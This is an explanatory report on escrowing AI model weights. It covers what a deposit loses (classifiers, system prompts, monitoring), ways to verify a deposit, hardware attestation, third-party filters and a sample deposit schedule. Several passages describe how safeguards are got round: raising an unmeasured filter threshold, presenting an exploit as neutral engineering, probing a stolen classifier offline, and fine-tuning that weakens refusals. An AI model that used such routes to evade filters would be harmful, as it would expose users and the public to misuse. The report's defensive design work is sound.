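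When the operator of .wed failed to keep its directory running in 2017, ICANN put Nominet in charge. According to Domain Incite, .wed had only about 40 names, so the rescue is weak evidence of how the scheme would cope with a million names. Nominet describes .nowruz as the first emergency transfer completed with DNSSEC intact, so the signatures had apparently not survived earlier transfers. A domain can work without them, so most visitors would not have noticed.

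### The same failures in a model deposit

| Failure | In software | In a model deposit | What the beneficiary would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing component | Licence keys that couldn't activate new cash registers | No classifiers, or no code to connect them | Normal answers |
| Outdated deposit | Source code older than the program in use | A prompt or probe made for an earlier model | Normal answers |
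| Missing instructions | No build instructions | No chat template or sampling settings | Fluent answers, perhaps slightly odd |
| Another company's component | A spell checker | A filter or fallback model that the developer licensed | An error, or normal answers if engineers bypass the missing part |
| Unwritten knowledge | How to rebuild the program | Why a filter's threshold is where it is | Nothing until someone changes it |
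| Disputed release | Weeks of waiting | Weeks of waiting | No service |
| Bankruptcy | No more maintenance | No retraining or monitoring | Normal answers, with weakening protection |
| Missing live environment | No cloud accounts or database | No logs or account checks | Normal answers |

In Raymond's comparison, weights are more like the meal than the recipe. Engineers can run them but can't read them to find and correct a faulty line. The recipe would be the training data, the training code and the developer's methods, and few beneficiaries could afford to use it. So even a perfect deposit of weights leaves the beneficiary with a working product it can't properly repair, which software escrow was meant to prevent. Fine-tuning allows some repairs, but it can also weaken the model's refusals.

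EscrowTech's suggestion that customers share programmers could work better for models than for software. Several hospitals with the same weights could pay for one team to maintain their classifiers. They would also regain some of the developer's ability to see attacks across many customers if they pooled their attack reports, although patient confidentiality would limit what they could share.

ICANN accredited a company called Top Class Names, which soon changed its name to RegisterFly and later reported new management. ICANN had never approved RegisterFly itself, and it calls this back-door accreditation. A company that wanted a restricted model could likewise get around a developer's vetting by buying a beneficiary that had already passed it.

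### Failures that nobody notices

If source code lacks a component, the first build usually fails, so the engineers know there is a problem. But a model without its classifiers, monitoring or system prompt still passes any test that checks only whether it works.

Some faults in escrowed software can also stay hidden. The retailer with the faulty licence keys could have used its existing cash registers for years before it tried to add one. And some faults in a model deposit are obvious, such as a damaged file or a wrong decryption key. But a model service can keep running without most of the parts that exist for safety.

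Ordinary use may not reveal the problem for a long time. Suppose the hospital's public service gets one harmful request a day, and the model fails as often as Fable 5.1 did in Anthropic's single-turn tests. It would give a bad answer about once every 213 days with the claude.ai prompt and about once every 19 days without it. Both rates are low enough to miss among thousands of ordinary conversations, and people who want harmful help are unlikely to complain when they get it.

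Model escrow therefore needs a level of verification beyond reading, building and running the deposit. Before releasing the deposit, the agent could send the same harmful and harmless requests to the developer's live service and to a system rebuilt from the deposit, then compare the responses, rather than leaving the hospital to make that comparison after the release.

The test set of harmful requests has to be large, because a small one would often miss the loss. At Fable 5.1's failure rate without a prompt, ten requests would produce no bad answer 58% of the time, while a hundred would produce none only about 0.4% of the time.

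The agent should also record which part of the system stopped each request. If the model refuses every harmful request that a broken filter lets through, the count of harmful answers will be zero. The hospital would find out that the filter was broken only when a jailbreak got past the model's refusals.

ICANN's standby scheme would need a similar change before anyone copied it for AI. Its thresholds mostly measure downtime, but a model that loses its filters stays online. A standby operator for AI models would also need a safety threshold, such as the number of known harmful requests that get past the filters in a day.

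## Arrangements for holding model weights outside the developer

A hospital that uses Claude Fable through Anthropic's API can't put the model's weights in escrow by itself, because it doesn't have them. According to Codekeeper's *AI escrow. Secure your AI stack end to end*, the same is true of any model that another company hosts. The hospital can deposit its own prompts, deployment settings, agents and workflows, along with any fine-tuned version it has the right to deposit. The deposit will include Claude Fable's weights only if Anthropic also signs the contract and supplies them.

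### What escrow companies sell

Codekeeper suggests customers redeploy their deposits "on the same model or another". If the hospital switches to another company's hosted model, it loses whatever safe behaviour was in Fable's weights but gains a service with its own filters and staff. That could well be safer than running Fable's weights without filters. But the hospital's clinicians would have to retest its prompt on the new model before the patient who has stopped eating used it.

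When a developer does take part, Codekeeper offers to hold five layers: application code, models, model deployments, agents and prompts, and workflows. The list still omits filters and monitoring. Escode's *What is software escrow* defines AI escrow more narrowly, as covering the weights, the training schemas and the hyperparameters (settings that control training). Those would help an engineer retrain the model, but the definition leaves out even the system prompt.

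A customer can ask for more to be deposited, and Codekeeper accepts manual uploads of test sets and runbooks (written instructions for operating a system). It also checks every month that the agreed layers are present, and its more expensive plan includes up to four test rebuilds a year. But these checks compare the deposit with the agreed list, so they won't detect that a classifier is missing if it was never listed.

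The basic service starts at $599 a month for one application, and the plan with rebuilds starts at $1,019. Codekeeper also offers a plan, starting at $1,799 a month, in which it pays to keep the provider's hosting and data services running for an agreed period after the provider stops. This option could preserve the most safety because any classifiers on those servers would stay connected to the model. But nobody would be retraining them, and the hospital would still have to rebuild everything before the period ended.

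Codekeeper also suggests some release conditions that a customer might adapt to cover safety. One is a lasting fall in the model's performance below agreed benchmarks, and a hospital could add a fall in the harmless response rate. But releasing the weights would be a poor remedy for failing filters, since the hospital might then have no filters at all. The hospital would do better to demand a repair, with the right to end the contract if the developer didn't make one.

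All these descriptions come from companies that sell escrow, and the contracts their customers sign are private. Some contracts may include classifiers, but a customer who accepts the standard list will probably not get them.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The US government has already received a frontier model's weights. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought the weights of o3, a reasoning model, in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet.

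This resembles an escrow release in that one known organisation runs a closed model on its own hardware. But OpenAI was still in business and had chosen to deliver the weights. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised to review use cases selectively and provide safety advice from researchers with security clearances. The beneficiary of an escrow agreement with a bankrupt developer would not get this help.

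OpenAI's announcement did not mention classifiers or say who would monitor the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on a classified network, on a machine that researchers from three nuclear laboratories shared. It didn't mention filters or monitoring either. Vox reported that scientists used the model from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT.

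The laboratories may have strong safeguards that they don't discuss in public. Users of a classified network also need security clearances, so Los Alamos screens them much more strictly than a hospital could screen its patients. The public record shows that a developer can physically deliver frontier weights to a laboratory, but not how safely the model behaves there.

Los Alamos also changed how it used the model after delivery. At first, scientists used it for many kinds of research. The laboratory then moved Venado to a secure network, as it had always planned, and used the model for national security work such as studying how plutonium ages. A filter that blocked questions about nuclear weapons might have suited the earlier work but would have obstructed the later work. Beneficiaries may therefore need the right to change a filter's rules as well as a copy of the filter.

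Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the system. A beneficiary that depends on a model will be reluctant to switch it off when a filter fails, so it should decide beforehand who has the authority to do so.

OpenAI chose a different arrangement for the Pentagon in February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a classified service that runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI operating the safeguards, updating the classifiers and keeping security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI also said it would not supply models without safety training. It argued that this arrangement lets it check independently whether the Pentagon is respecting the agreed limits on use. Its claims about the strength of the safeguards deserve some caution, because it was defending a controversial deal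 and comparing itself favourably with Anthropic.

The cloud service keeps nearly all the layers of safeguards that a deposit of weights would lose, but it depends on OpenAI, which can end the contract if the government breaks it. The department would then have no copy of the model to run. Such a contract would do little to reassure a ministry that wants escrow because it fears losing its supplier.

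### Promises to preserve old models

Developers can also promise to keep retired models themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* said this went beyond anything seen at other AI companies.

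Anthropic gave several reasons for its commitment to preserve model weights, including the needs of users and researchers and the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences. It also promised to save a report on each retired model, with an interview in which the model can state its preferences. The commitment doesn't mention system prompts, classifiers or monitoring records. If Anthropic revived Fable 5 in 2030 from its weights alone, it would have to supply new safeguards, though it would presumably have the staff to do that.

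Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does little for an escrow customer, because it lasts only as long as the company and gives nobody else a right to the weights. Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still reach it on claude.ai and others can request it through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Since Anthropic runs the service, it can still monitor use and add new filters. It hasn't promised to keep every retired model available, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

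Outsiders can't easily check that a company has kept its old weights. *Proof of retention*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have the company register a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still holds them. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. The proposal estimates that storage would cost about $10,000 over thirty years. A company could cheat by registering a file of zeros, so an auditor would first have to confirm that the fingerprint belonged to the real model.

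According to the proposal, this is strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies. That helps prevent theft, but the customer gets nothing to run if the company fails. An escrow agent could still use the same method to show its customers that it holds every file in the deposit, including the classifiers. The customers would need a separate test of whether those files worked.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

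Once weights leave the developer's servers, a contract can require the beneficiary to use a filter but can't make the filter run. In September 2026 the computer security company OPAQUE published a draft standard that might help, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes the company's Imran Siddique: "WCM protects the model from the customer." Siddique also explains the method in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. It works as follows:

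1. The developer encrypts the weights and prepares a manifest, a file that identifies them and lists the software that may run them. The developer and a custodian both sign it. The custodian, which could be an escrow agent, runs a service that holds the decryption key.
2. The customer starts the serving software inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware feature that isolates a program from other software on the same machine.
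3. The software asks the key service for a challenge, a value that works only once.
4. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation. It combines the challenge with a measurement of the software (a cryptographic fingerprint of the program) and a temporary public key.
5. The key service checks the signatures, confirms that the measurement is on the approved list, and makes sure that the statement is recent and that nobody has revoked the approval.
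6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only the program that sent the statement can read it. Otherwise it sends no key.
7. The program has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to do so, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

OPAQUE designed this mainly to protect developers' intellectual property, but a developer could also use it to enforce safeguards. The developer could put the classifiers, their thresholds, the system prompt and the code connecting them into one software package, and approve only that package. If an engineer at the hospital removed the input classifier, the measurement would change and the key service would not unlock the weights.

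The same lock would prevent some accidental damage to the model's refusals. The hospital's engineers would never hold the unencrypted weights, so they could fine-tune or compress the model only with software the developer had approved for the purpose. But the hospital would also lose an easy way to run the model on cheaper hardware.

Attestation protects a filter only if the measurement covers everything that determines what the filter blocks. If the developer measured the classifier but left its threshold in a separate settings file, an engineer could raise the threshold until the filter blocked nothing, and the measurement would stay the same. The Agentic AI Foundation article gives a similar warning about theft, noting that approved software that can export the weights can still do so after attestation. The key service can confirm only that the hospital is running the approved program,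 so somebody else has to establish that the program is safe.

The public demonstration tested only the decision to release a key. Siddique gave the key service one approved measurement and one altered measurement, and it released the key only for the approved one. According to Pogorelec, the demonstration is an ordinary Python program that uses synthetic attestations and a placeholder key, and it doesn't load any weights. The accompanying 91 tests all pass, but they check the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors, the chips that run most large models.

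OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. Even on real hardware, an attacker may be able to extract a signing key from the chip, and the key service can't distinguish a signature made with a stolen key from a genuine one. A beneficiary has the machine in its own building, which makes a physical attack easier. The hospital is unlikely to try one, but a government with a strong interest in removing the filters might.

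An escrow system also needs people to maintain it after the developer has closed. Each security update to the serving software changes the software's measurement, so somebody must approve the new version. If only the developer can sign the approval, the hospital will eventually have to choose between running outdated software and losing the model. The contract therefore has to name a successor who can sign, and require that successor to rerun the safety tests before signing.

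The custodian's service also has to stay online. If the software must renew its permission every day, an outage of just over a day would shut down the hospital's model. With a 90-day interval, the model could keep running through a long outage, but the custodian might need up to 90 days to cut off a beneficiary that misused the model.

### Filters from other suppliers

If the developer won't deposit its classifiers, the beneficiary can download substitutes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, presents two filters for requests, built by much the same method as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Their rules divide harmful and harmless uses into 2,940 narrow subjects. For each harmful subject, Astroware also generated harmless requests with similar vocabulary, so that the filters would learn to judge intent instead of reacting to alarming words.

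On seven public test sets, the smaller filter missed 9.5% of harmful requests on average and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 score was 90.9, the best of the open filters in the comparison. The larger version reached 92.0 and wrongly flagged 3.5%. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags. Precision depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. Suppose the hospital gets 1,000 requests a day, one of which is harmful. The smaller filter, at its average error rates, would catch the harmful request about nine days in ten and wrongly flag about 43 harmless ones every day. Precision would be about 2%, and F1 would fall from 90.9 to about 4, although the filter's error rates had not changed.

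As with Jev, ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms than that. Still, a high F1 score on a public benchmark doesn't show how many of the hospital's patients the filter would interrupt. The hospital should run the filter on a few weeks of its own traffic, without blocking anything, and then set the threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves the choice of threshold to whoever deploys the filter.

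A second filter checks the model's answers. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, trained it to estimate after each token (a word or piece of a word) whether the answer has become harmful. The filter stops the answer if one estimate reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70.

The first version had a serious fault that didn't show in its ordinary scores. Lenin and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the answer. This shortcut had worked in training because almost 98% of the harmful training answers were harmful from the first token. They then trained it on 106,043 more answers designed to correct the fault and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. The average F1 score on six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and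 false alarms fell by 38%.

With its original fault, the filter would have repeated the input filter's work, making it a poor second layer. The corrected version takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each of 64 simultaneous answers on one H100, which is fast enough for live conversations. A separate version covers 17 languages and scored 83.1 on a multilingual test.

These filters could give a beneficiary useful general protection. HaloGuard's rules include self-harm and eating disorders, which Fable's classifiers don't cover. But the filters probably wouldn't replace Fable's broad cybersecurity filter, because HaloGuard is trained to allow defensive security work. An attacker who described an exploit as a neutral engineering task might therefore get past both HaloGuard and the model's own refusals.

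The mismatch is worse for agents. An agent writing an exploit does much of its work through tool calls, the commands it sends to other software, and HaloGuard 2.0 doesn't cover those. A ministry that replaced Fable's filters with HaloGuard could truthfully report that it filtered both requests and answers, yet have little protection against the misuse that most worried Fable's developer. The ministry would need to test HaloGuard on the subjects the developer restricted, and could also remove the agent's access to hacking tools.

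### A worked deposit schedule

A contract can prevent many of these gaps by listing each part of the safe service separately. The table shows terms a hospital might agree to for an imaginary model called Heron 2. The figures are invented.

| Item | Entry in the schedule | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The final version served to customers, identified by fingerprint | Receiving an early snapshot or the helpful-only version |
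| Prompt and settings | The system prompt, chat template and sampling settings for that version | Using instructions written for another model |
| Classifiers | Input and output classifiers, with their written rules and training examples | Having filters that nobody can retrain |
| Thresholds | Block requests at 0.6 and stop answers at 0.8 | Running the right filter at the wrong setting |
| Connecting code | The software that sends text to the classifiers and enforces their decisions | Recording a harmful request without blocking it |
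| Fallback model | The full weights of Heron Mini and a licence to run it | Leaving doctors without an answer |
| Safety tests | Four private test sets, with scores from the live service | Accepting any model that loads and replies |
| Operator | A named company with staff on call, and a deputy | Having nobody to read the alarms |
| Update duty | The developer replaces the full set with every new version; after release, the operator repairs the classifiers within 14 days of a serious jailbreak | Relying on filters that attackers already know how to beat |

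The operator should sign the contract too, and the hospital needs to set aside money to pay the operator. Otherwise the promises in the last two rows would come only from a company that may no longer exist.

For Heron 2, the agent would run the four safety tests on both the live service and a system rebuilt from the deposit. The first test is 400 long conversations about self-harm, and the second is 1,000 jailbreak attempts. In the third, the agent would send 500 stored harmful answers directly to the output classifier. In the fourth, it would ask 1,000 harmless medical questions and count how many get no answer.

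| System tested | Good self-harm conversations | Jailbreaks answered | Stored harmful answers caught | Harmless questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | 94% | 2% | 95% | 1% |
| Complete deposit | 93% | 2% | 95% | 1% |
| No system prompt | 62% | 3% | 95% | 1% |
| No input classifier | 94% | 12% | 95% | 1% |
| No output classifier | 94% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| No fallback model | 94% | 2% | 95% | 7% |

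Each missing part shows up in a different column. The drop without a system prompt is about as large as the one Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1. The jailbreak test does not detect that the output classifier is missing, and it would not have done so in Zhou and colleagues' system either. Sending harmful answers directly to the classifier does detect this.

Scores will vary slightly even when nothing is missing. For two runs of the same size, a simple allowance for chance is

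allowance = 2 × √(2 × n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of requests in each run and p is the expected failure rate. With 1,000 jailbreaks and a rate of 2%, the allowance is about 13. The live service gave 20 harmful answers, so the agent should look for a fault if the rebuilt system gives more than 33. The system without an input classifier gives 120. The system without a prompt gives 30, which is within the allowance, so the agent would need the self-harm conversations to detect that fault.

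Before the contract starts, the developer should also produce the rows for incomplete systems by switching off one part at a time. If removing a classifier changes none of the scores, the tests can't detect its absence and the agent needs better tests. The agent should itself run the tests on the live service, because a developer that supplied the expected scores could set them low enough for a poor deposit to pass.

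The agent could hold an unannounced drill to check whether the operator still has staff watching for misuse, which none of these tests would reveal. It would send a long series of jailbreak attempts from a test account and time how long the operator took to lock the account. A drill every few months would also show whether the staff on the contact list still worked there.

### Whether to deposit the classifiers

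A developer might object that putting its classifiers in escrow would help attackers. An attacker on a live service risks a ban with each request, but a thief with the classifier's files could test millions of requests in private and use the classifier's internal calculations to search for ones it lets through. Anthropic hasn't published the weights of its Constitutional Classifiers. An attack developed on a stolen copy might work against every customer of the live service.

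Keeping the classifiers out of the deposit would do little to protect the escrowed model. A thief who took the deposit would have the main model's weights and could run them without a filter. Including the classifiers endangers other people who still rely on them, and the extent of that danger depends on why the deposit was released. If the developer has closed, its public service has also ended, and only other beneficiaries would be exposed. If it has withdrawn from one country or raised its prices, it may still be using those classifiers to protect millions of users.

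The developer could reduce the risk by training a separate set of classifiers for escrow, using the same rules. Some attacks would still work on both sets, but a thief could not study an exact copy of the live filter. The developer could also lock the classifiers to approved hardware along with the model, or store them with a second escrow agent so that one theft would not expose both the model and the classifiers.

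The case for depositing the classifiers is strong for a hospital worried mainly about insolvency, because it would otherwise have to run the model without them when the developer can no longer help. A ministry that wants a release after a trade dispute is asking the developer to take a greater risk, so it might have to accept the separately trained classifiers or let a custodian run the filters for it.
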